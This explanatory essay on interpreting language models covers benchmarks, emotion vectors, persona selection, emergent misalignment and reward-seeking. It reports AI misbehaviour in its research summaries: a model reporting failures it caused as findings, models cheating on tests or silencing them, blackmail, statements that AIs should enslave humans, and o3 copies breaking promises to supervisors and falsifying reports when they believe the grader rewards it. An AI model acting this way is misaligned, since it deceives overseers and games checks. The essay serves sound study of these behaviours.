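Models with nearly equal scores on an index can also have different strengths across its benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

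*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's October round, in which those two earlier models both averaged 65 per cent. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A manager might suspect laziness if a talented graduate did this, but the model's behaviour may have a different cause. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that called for judgement. One possible explanation is that people tend to choose benchmark tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models towards them.

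This remains a hypothesis, because nobody has traced the token-limit mistake to a circuit. Epoch's scores also depend on one organisation's tasks and standards. The Remote Labor Index, which measures whether a paying client would accept a model's work on freelance projects, has produced similar results over a wider range of jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent of the projects to that standard, up from 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the index first appeared.

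The gaps also change over time. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the unevenness no longer consists of simple errors or hallucinations, which makes it harder to describe. The exam analogy holds only in a fairly weak form. A model's high score is good evidence of how it will do on similar tasks, but worse evidence about unfamiliar tasks than a person's score would be.

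### Texture and shape

An image-recognition network can label thousands of photographs of cats correctly while relying mainly on texture, where people rely mainly on shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019) with pictures in which the two cues disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. When people's answers matched one of the two cues, they matched the shape 96 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, the figure was 22 per cent, and the rest of its answers matched the texture.

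Ordinary photographs hide the difference between recognising shape and recognising texture, because a cat's outline nearly always comes with fur. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge (2019) showed how well a network can classify photographs by texture alone. Their network used patches of about 32 by 32 pixels and ignored how the patches were arranged. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 87.6 per cent of photographs.

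The preference for texture came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A network of the same design, trained on these images, chose shape 81 per cent of the time. Katherine Hermann and colleagues (2020) got a similar shift towards shape by cropping the photographs less severely and adding blur and colour changes. In 2023, a Google vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose shape 87 per cent of the time.

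The original diagnosis may have been too simple, because a test that makes two cues compete allows only two answers and can't reveal a third strategy. Tom Burgert and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed one kind of information at a time and concluded that these networks had depended mainly on small local shapes.

More recent work compares which things networks and people find similar. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. A model can do this by finding the most similar pair:

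P(C is the odd one out) = exp(*s*AB) / (exp(*s*AB) + exp(*s*AC) + exp(*s*BC))

where *s*AB is the similarity of the vectors for pictures A and B. Suppose A is a green lizard, B a lettuce and C a brown bear. If the model gives the two green things a similarity of 3 and the other pairs 1, it picks the bear with a probability of 79 per cent. Most people would pick the lettuce.

The researchers first adjusted one model's vectors to fit a large collection of human judgements. They then used that model to generate many more judgements and trained other models on them. The retrained models agreed with people more often and learned new categories better from a few examples. They group things more as people do, which makes their mistakes easier to anticipate. But the training rewarded matching judgements, and a network could produce those through steps quite unlike the ones in a human visual system.

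### Representations of emotion

Models write that they are happy to help or sorry about a mistake. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that fits neither the view that models feel these things nor the view that the words are only a habit of style.

Researchers had a language model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text, which left one vector per emotion. The vectors responded to what a situation meant as well as to emotional words. In a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only the number of milligrams from a safe dose to a dangerous one changed the vectors' activity.

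To test whether the vectors affected the model's choices, the researchers listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between pairs of them. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Activities that activated the vector for "blissful" tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the one for "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74).

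They then added an emotion vector while the model read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another would now win about 77 per cent of them with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that had correlated most strongly with the model's preferences also changed them most. The vectors also affected how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or used blackmail.

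This is good evidence against the idea that a model's emotional language corresponds to nothing inside it. It leaves some doubt about what the vectors do in the choice experiment, because adding the "blissful" vector to the description of an activity might make the model read the activity as more pleasant without changing anything like a mood.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that is modelled on that of a person with an emotion and produced by an internal representation of that emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything. These representations probably come from pretraining, because representing frustration makes it easier to predict what a frustrated customer will write next. An emotion vector can therefore be active because of the situation of the user, a character, or the assistant the model is playing. The researchers found no lasting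 activity that stored the assistant's own emotional state, whereas a person's anger persists in the body and brain even when nobody mentions it. Attention can retrieve representations of emotions from earlier in the conversation, which may serve a similar function.

Comparing a model to a human is useful for predicting the model's behaviour, but much less useful for explaining its cause. The Stanford Luo Lab's comment *how emotions affect llms* calls it debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us anything about those in brains.

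### A model that predicts human choices

Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a model to behave like people in psychology experiments. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), they collected more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments and wrote them out as text. They then created Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and what the participant had done so far.

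Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen better than psychologists' specialised models did in almost every experiment. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for those models, which means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64 per cent instead of 57 per cent. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, and its activations predicted brain scans better after the extra training than before.

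Critics question whether any of this shows that Centaur works like a mind. Part of the difficulty is that it sees a participant's earlier choices. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines and repeats the previous choice 80 per cent of the time. A rule that gives "same again" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

compared with 0.69 for guessing. The rule predicts fairly well, yet it contains no payoffs, no learning and no reason why the person repeats anything.

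Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur for behaviour that no human could produce. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could recall as many as 256. It could also give reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A, and Centaur often still predicted the answers from the original experiment. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025) ran Centaur through experiments without a real participant's choices to follow, and its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

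These results count heavily against treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, because such a theory should fail where people fail. They matter less for its use as a measuring instrument. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple psychological model did not, then used them to improve the simple model. This method works even if Centaur makes its predictions in an entirely inhuman way, as long as they are accurate.

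### "Believes", "wants" and "understands"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes it will do what it was designed to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act sensibly on those beliefs and wants. Someone playing a chess computer can't calculate its next move from its circuits, but can reasonably expect it to take an undefended queen.

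Dennett held that if we can predict a system's behaviour reliably and in enough detail by attributing beliefs and desires to it, the system really has beliefs. This view is attractive for language models because the alternatives work poorly for them. Predicting a model's output from the physical stance means doing billions of multiplications. The design stance predicts behaviour from what each part was designed to do, which works well for explicit programs, but nobody designed the part of Haiku that does addition.

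The intentional stance also makes words like "believes" testable. If Haiku believes that Michael Jordan plays basketball, it should say so however the question is worded and draw the obvious conclusions. Saying that Haiku believes Michael Batkin plays pickleball predicts the same consistency, but if Haiku is only guessing, there is no reason to expect it. Models edited to state a new fact are an intermediate case. They answered most direct questions about the fact correctly but few questions that depended on it indirectly, so saying that they believe it predicts more consistency than they showed.

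For "wants", the corresponding test is whether a model pursues the same outcome by different routes and when the wording changes. Sonnet 4.5's choices between activities are a first step towards this test, though each was a single token in answer to a question. "Understands" implies a grasp of the whole method, so anyone who said that GPT-4 understood shift ciphers would have wrongly expected it to do equally well on likely and unlikely messages.

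The best-known objection to relying on behaviour alone comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation of limited length. It would pass any test of conversation by looking up the answer, and Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. No such machine could exist, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² sequences of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the example shows that most people care how a system arrives at its answers, which researchers can partly find out for language models.

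Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that lack them, was a problem long before trained networks could write. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, an explicit program that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's sentences. It might answer "I am unhappy" with "How long have you been unhappy?" Some users confided in it, even though anyone who read its rules could see that none of them represented what unhappiness is.

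Murray Shanahan makes a related argument about modern systems in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argues that when someone asks a bare language model who first walked on the Moon, the model is really computing which words are likely to come next in text like that. Shanahan accepts "knows" as a convenient shorthand but warns against using it to draw conclusions that hold only for people. The warning is sound, but "predicts the next word" describes only what the model computes, which is Marr's top level. It doesn't specify whether the model uses an intermediate step such as Texas, or a representation of an Othello board.

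The opposite error is to deny a capacity because its mechanism is unfamiliar. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, describes two forms of this error. The first is to take a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when something else caused the failure. Gemma3-27B, for example, failed to detect most injected concepts until researchers removed the direction associated with refusal. The second is to dismiss a success because the model did not do the task the way a human would.

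Whether the second kind of dismissal is justified depends on what the word requires. A cash register adds even though it works in binary. Dehaene and Naccache take a similar position on consciousness, but others disagree, and no agreed test for feelings could settle the matter. Addition is easier to test. The small network that added by rotating positions on circles never carried a 1, but it gave the right answer for nearly all the pairs left out of its training.

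## What training does and does not reveal about a model

Researchers could not have predicted from the training setup alone that the small network would add by rotation, and had to look inside it to find out. The setup did narrow down the possibilities, because it fixed which answers the network had to get right and included weight decay, which discouraged memorising them. Knowing how a language model was trained similarly narrows down how it might work, without showing which method it learned.

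Developers train current models in several stages. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) lists pretraining on web text, a middle stage on high-quality text and worked reasoning, and reinforcement learning (RL). The middle stage overlaps with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL now generally uses more computing power than pretraining. For example, Beam's developers recently pretrained the model on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 chips for four weeks.

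All these stages adjust the same weights, so researchers can't tell from a finished weight which stage set it. They usually find out what a stage contributed by comparing copies of the model saved before and after it.

### "Next-token predictor" names a task

Calling a language model just a next-token predictor, as people often do, describes what pretraining rewards but not how the model makes its predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this training with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction. Someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use an evolved brain to choose celibacy. Evolution explains why people have brains that can add, but not the steps they follow to add.

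The model that continued a text with fixed line lengths had to predict line breaks, because a line break is itself a token. Researchers at Anthropic found that it represents the number of characters in the line as a position along a coiled curve in about six dimensions, and compares this with the line length by rotating one curve against another. Someone who knew only the task might have guessed instead that the model learned how often a line break follows each word, or that it has a counter that goes up by one with each character. Astral Codex Ten explains the six dimensions as a compromise between giving every count its own direction, which would take 100 dimensions for a 100-character line, and using a single direction, which would not separate neighbouring counts clearly enough.

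The essay also argues that people are next-token predictors of a sort, since the brain may learn largely by predicting its next sensory input. That theory, predictive coding, is influential but contested, and the main argument does not depend on it. The main argument refutes the claim that a system trained to predict text cannot reason or represent the world, but it does not show that a particular model does either.

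The training task is a better guide to a model's likely mistakes. Researchers used it to predict correctly that models would decode ciphers less accurately when the answer was an unlikely sentence.

### Why human-sounding text is weak evidence

People wrote almost all the text in early pretraining collections, so a model learns to write as people do, whatever its internal workings. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, attribute such statements to the human characters that models learn to imitate. A system that imitates people is about as likely to write "our bodies" as a person is, so the phrase is no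 evidence that a human-like process produced it. The same is true of models' statements about feelings.

Behaviour that matches a model's emotional language is limited evidence of a corresponding internal state. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while it played Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse at the same time. A model that had learned to continue stories could produce both the words and the mistakes, because characters in stories also make bad decisions when they panic. To show that the panic was more than a figure of speech, researchers would need to find an internal state that caused both, as they did when they changed Sonnet 4.5's choices by adding emotion vectors.

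### Does post-training choose a character?

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a chatbot's behaviour is best understood as role play, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who plays it picks an object at the start and answers questions about it. A model can play the part of someone who has picked an object without having picked one itself. If the user reruns the final reveal from the same point in the conversation, the model may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers.

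Marks and colleagues develop this idea into the persona selection model. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting the text of a novel or a forum argument requires some idea of what the people in it believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The researchers therefore think it is reasonable to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and preferences, as readers do with characters in a novel, but they are more doubtful about attributing beliefs and preferences to the network that generates its text.

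Lu and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this inside models. They identified a direction in activation space with the Assistant at one extreme, near helpful human professionals. When they pushed models toward the other extreme, the models seemed to stop identifying themselves as AI assistants. The same direction exists in the pretrained versions, where it separates human characters who resemble an assistant from those who do not, so post-training did not create it.

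There are several alternatives to the persona account. One is that post-training teaches many separate habits, such as apologising after an error or refusing certain requests, with no character behind them. Others think there is a character but doubt that it explains everything. They picture the model as a monster wearing a friendly mask, pursuing its own aims by playing the Assistant. At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims at all. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the persona explains.

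Models also make mistakes that no human character would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare such errors to a character in a novel saying that water boils at 50°C because the author didn't know better. On this persona account, the network is portraying a knowledgeable assistant badly. This may well be right, but it makes the account hard to refute, since any inhuman behaviour could be explained as a poor portrayal. The account is more convincing when it predicts something surprising.

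### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to respond to ordinary programming requests with code that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

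If training had taught only a habit, the model should have written insecure code and otherwise stayed the same. The persona account asks what kind of character would have written the training examples:

odds of malicious to helpful = odds before × P(insecure code, if malicious) / P(insecure code, if helpful)

Suppose the odds that an assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, a malicious assistant inserts a security hole half the time, and a helpful one does so by mistake 1 per cent of the time. Each example of an inserted security hole then multiplies the odds by 50, so after two examples they are 2.5 to 1 in favour of malice. Gradient descent may have a similar effect on the model, though it doesn't carry out this calculation.

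The formula also predicts that the problem should disappear when the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. Both kinds of assistant will then supply it, so the last fraction is about 1. Researchers found that the same code did not make models broadly misaligned when it was paired with prompts that requested it. Developers now use this as a technique called inoculation prompting.

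Another explanation is that training strengthens a general tendency towards harm without changing the model's character. Some of the evidence fits this equally well. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that was more active in misaligned versions and could be used to increase or reduce the bad behaviour. The feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so it could represent a type of person or just nastiness. But a tendency towards harm can't explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. The bird names and the number of states are connected only by the kind of person who would use them.

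Good behaviour can also generalise. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL to strengthen beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The resulting models did better on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas the training had not covered.

### Traits that the training data do not show

The persona account works less well when behaviour depends on the setting. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model first learned about ways to cheat on coding tasks from documents. It then learned to cheat during RL on real coding environments and became broadly misaligned. After later safety training, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved as a coding agent. If training had selected one character, the model should have behaved similarly in both settings. The account could allow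 different settings to call up different characters, but it would then predict less.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for traces of this history in the J-space, the part of the activations made up of concepts a model is ready to put into words. They gave four saved copies of the model 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a program that checks credit card numbers, and counted words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the J-lens at the start of the reply. The copy saved before training on the documents showed almost none. These words were already common after training on the documents alone, before the model had received any reward. They became more common after RL and partly declined after safety training. At the early stage, the words may not show an intention to deceive, because documents about AIs that cheat at coding could have linked coding with cheating.

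Someone who reads the training data may also miss where a trait came from. In subliminal learning, a model with a trait generates data that seem unrelated to it, and a second model trained on those data acquires the trait. A model that prefers owls can pass on the preference through lists of numbers if both models started from the same weights. The persona account has trouble explaining this, because nobody could guess from a list of numbers that its author likes owls.

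In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found something similar in the training of Google's Gemini. They studied traits such as confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in one contrived test. Removing examples that showed a trait often worked poorly. These two traits came mainly from the "teacher" model that had written the example responses. For some small sets of prompts, getting the responses from a different teacher removed the trait, while leaving the prompts out did not. Engels and Nanda do not know which examples, or which properties of them, pass the traits on.

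### The Assistant's point of view

Post-training also changes what a model represents while it reads. Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained model with its pretrained version on a message in which a user reports taking Tylenol and feeling no more pain. The J-lens showed the following words while the models were still reading that sentence:

| Dose in the message | Pretrained model | Post-trained model |
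|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg, a standard dose | pain, now, feels | safely, safe, maximum |
| 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose | pain, now, feels | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

In nine messages that mentioned a death in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" also appeared earlier in the post-trained model. Both versions then wrote similar condolences, so comparing their replies would not have revealed the difference.

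A likely reason is how the model was trained. During pretraining, the model has to predict every word of a message, so its activations at each word are needed to predict the next one. Post-training focuses on the Assistant's replies, so the model no longer has to predict what the user will write and can use the same activations to prepare its answer.

A model uses the same emotion vectors whether the emotion belongs to the user, a character or the Assistant, which suggests that it represents the Assistant much as it represents anyone else. But it also represents the Assistant's reactions throughout other speakers' text, which it doesn't do for ordinary characters. Post-training therefore seems to do more than pick one character from many. It seems to tie existing concepts especially closely to the Assistant.

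The J-space also contains signs that the model is checking the Assistant's behaviour. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then started its reply with the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" appeared much more strongly in the J-lens than it did in the pretrained model. The model still argued for the option it had not preferred in 88 per cent of cases. When the researchers started a reply with a factual error or an option that clearly didn't suit the person described, the model argued for the error only 3 per cent of the time.

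In another test, models copied a sentence while instructed not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but the concept still appeared in the J-lens. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials with the post-trained model and 17 per cent with the pretrained one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that the model registers its failure to follow the instruction. They have not shown that the failure causes these words, which might instead be a response to the instruction itself.

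### Training a model on reflections it never writes

If a model reasons with concepts that it is ready to put into words, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks it to comment. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training.

Researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's RL environments and stopped it at a random point in each. Sometimes the model had already done something wrong, such as making a function always return "False" to silence a failing test. The researchers then added a question like "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and a reflection based on principles from Claude's constitution. Training adjusted the weights only to make the reflection more likely, not to change how the model did the task.

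The researchers tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it had to summarise the work of an agent that had failed to find a bug and had secretly created one. In the other, it played a professional, such as a medical consultant, with hidden instructions to deceive the user. A language model graded the replies from 0, for full honesty, to 1. The researchers then suppressed the J-lens vectors for ethical and reflective words that had become more active with training:

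| Test | Model | Dishonesty score | With the vectors suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Invented bug | Trained on reflections | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden instructions | Trained on reflections | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the new honesty depended almost entirely on those vectors. In the second, about half of the improvement remained without them, so something else must also have changed. The invented-bug test used only 27 transcripts, and both results rely on a model's grading.

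The training contained no examples of a model behaving honestly in these situations. Someone interpreting a model therefore can't rule out a stage of training as the cause of a behaviour just because that stage's data contain no examples of it.

### Reward is not necessarily a goal

It is tempting to assume that a model trained with rewards wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that this doesn't follow. A basic form of RL changes the weights by

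change = step size × (reward − average reward) × gradient of log P(reply)

If the average reward is 0.4, training changes the weights to make a reply with a reward of 1 more likely and a reply with a reward of 0 less likely. The reward is a number in the training code that scales the change. The model does not have to receive or represent it. Turner compared reward to a chisel because it shapes the model without necessarily becoming the model's goal.

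Different tendencies can earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. A coding model could similarly learn to mark difficult tests as skipped without knowing that a grader counts them.

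A language model's training text describes graders and reward, so the model could learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that seeks reward and one that serves its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the users want.

### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented news articles, manuals and memos according to which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy learned the reverse. If the grader's preference matters more to the model, the two copies should write different code:

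grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the leadership prefers it

The documents had to describe more than one party's preference. In earlier trials, where they described only one, models tended to infer that the other parties wanted the same thing, so a change in a model's style did not show whom it was trying to please. The documents also never described how AIs behave, because a model might have imitated that behavior.

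The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The method also picked out a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. That version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

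They then applied it to four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a single RL run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later copies sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The copies' preferences changed much less when the choice did not involve the grader.

In another experiment, a model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it could not complete its task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

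| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any of the documents, the late copy broke the promise at about the 87 per cent rate shown in the table. Its honesty in the last column therefore came from a belief about the grader. In a second test, where a model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report, the late copy was again much more sensitive to this belief than the early copy.

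The result suggests that a model can come to care about the grader's judgement, though it does not overturn Turner's argument that reward need not become a goal. A model might want approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid being changed, and the test counts both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

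Not every kind of RL has this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo's RL was presumably much lighter than o3's, which might explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

### Why some traits spread during RL

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues (Apollo Research, December 2026), proposes a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could use it to test claims they have mostly argued about in words. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

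Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, split roughly evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in about 1,000 attempts if there are 10 kinds, but in only about 10 attempts if there are 1,000. A strategy that works on every kind can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in either case.

A model's behaviour before RL also affects the result, because RL can reinforce only what the model tries. A strategy that appears in 10 per cent of attempts gets ten times as many chances to be reinforced as one that appears in 1 per cent, and each success makes the successful strategy more common. Geodesic, a research group, calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic and studies how earlier training stages influence it. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

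This argument applies to honestly trying to do what the user asked as well as to reward-seeking, since both work across many tasks. The two strategies earn different rewards on tasks where the grader is wrong. If a grader accepts a faulty solution in 2 per cent of tasks, a model that aims to satisfy the grader can score slightly higher than one that aims to solve the problem. To work out which strategy RL favoured, an interpreter therefore needs to know how often the grader made mistakes, as well as what it was meant to reward.

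### How much fine-tuning changes inside

Large changes in behaviour can come from small changes in the weights. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted models' weights before RL from their weights afterwards. They found that they could replace the difference with a much simpler matrix and keep more than 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning. The simpler matrix has the form

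Δ*W* ≈ *s* *u* *v*ᵀ

where *s* is a number and *u* and *v* are vectors. When the layer receives an activation vector *h*, this adds *s*(*v*ᵀ*h*)*u* to the output. In other words, it measures how far *h* lies along one direction and adds a corresponding amount of another. A full matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while *s*, *u* and *v* together have 8,193.

A simple update like this seems more likely to redirect a model's existing abilities than to build new ones. But the 99 per cent refers only to reasoning scores, so the discarded part of the update could still affect something else, such as honesty.

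Studies of circuits also find that fine-tuning reuses much of what a model already has. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. Versions fine-tuned on arithmetic did this more accurately using essentially the same circuit, which had become better at handling information about the correct box's position. Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied small models, including some compiled with Tracr, whose original abilities they knew exactly. When fine-tuning seemed to remove an ability, it had usually added a thin "wrapper" that hid it, and a little more training brought the ability back.

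A finding about a pretrained model will often hold for the assistant built from it, and an assistant's failure to do something is weak evidence that it can't. Marks and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually work on the post-trained one as well. They also warn that concepts carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how much post-training leaves unchanged. Comparing the two models is also getting harder. Lambert doubts that there are still any pretrained models that have not already learned to write out their reasoning.

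When developers train a model on a signal they also use to judge it, such as its written reasoning or a probe's output, that signal can become less reliable.

### One behaviour, three training histories

Suppose a coding agent has promised not to edit a certain file, then finds that it can pass the tests only by editing it. The agent leaves the file alone and reports that it could not finish. What this says about the agent depends partly on its training:

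| Training history | Explanation it favours | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, with a prompt that contains conversations with a conscientious assistant | The model continues the text as that character would | Change the assistant in the prompt to a careless one |
| Later fine-tuning on reflections about honesty, with no reward for keeping promises | Concepts such as honesty have become active in situations like this | Suppress the J-lens vectors for those concepts |
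| RL with a grader that penalises broken promises | The model has a habit of keeping promises in coding tasks, or wants to satisfy the grader | Train two copies to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards |

If the pretrained model keeps its promise even when the prompt shows a careless assistant, the character-based explanation is probably wrong. If suppressing the vectors doesn't change how honest the model trained on reflections is, its honesty must depend on something else. After RL, two copies with opposite beliefs should behave alike if the model has only learned a habit, but differently if it is trying to get the grader's approval.

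A model's training history makes some explanations more likely but rarely rules out the others. A model that has only been pretrained has never been graded this way, but its training data includes text about AI training, so it could still imitate a character who cares about being graded. A commercial model has usually been through all of these kinds of training, so several causes may operate at once.

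Watching the agent keep more promises in the same conditions would not show which explanation is right, because they all predict that it will keep them. The late copy of o3 kept its promise in 91 per cent of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but in 13 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Someone who had seen only the first set of runs would have had good reason to call it honest.
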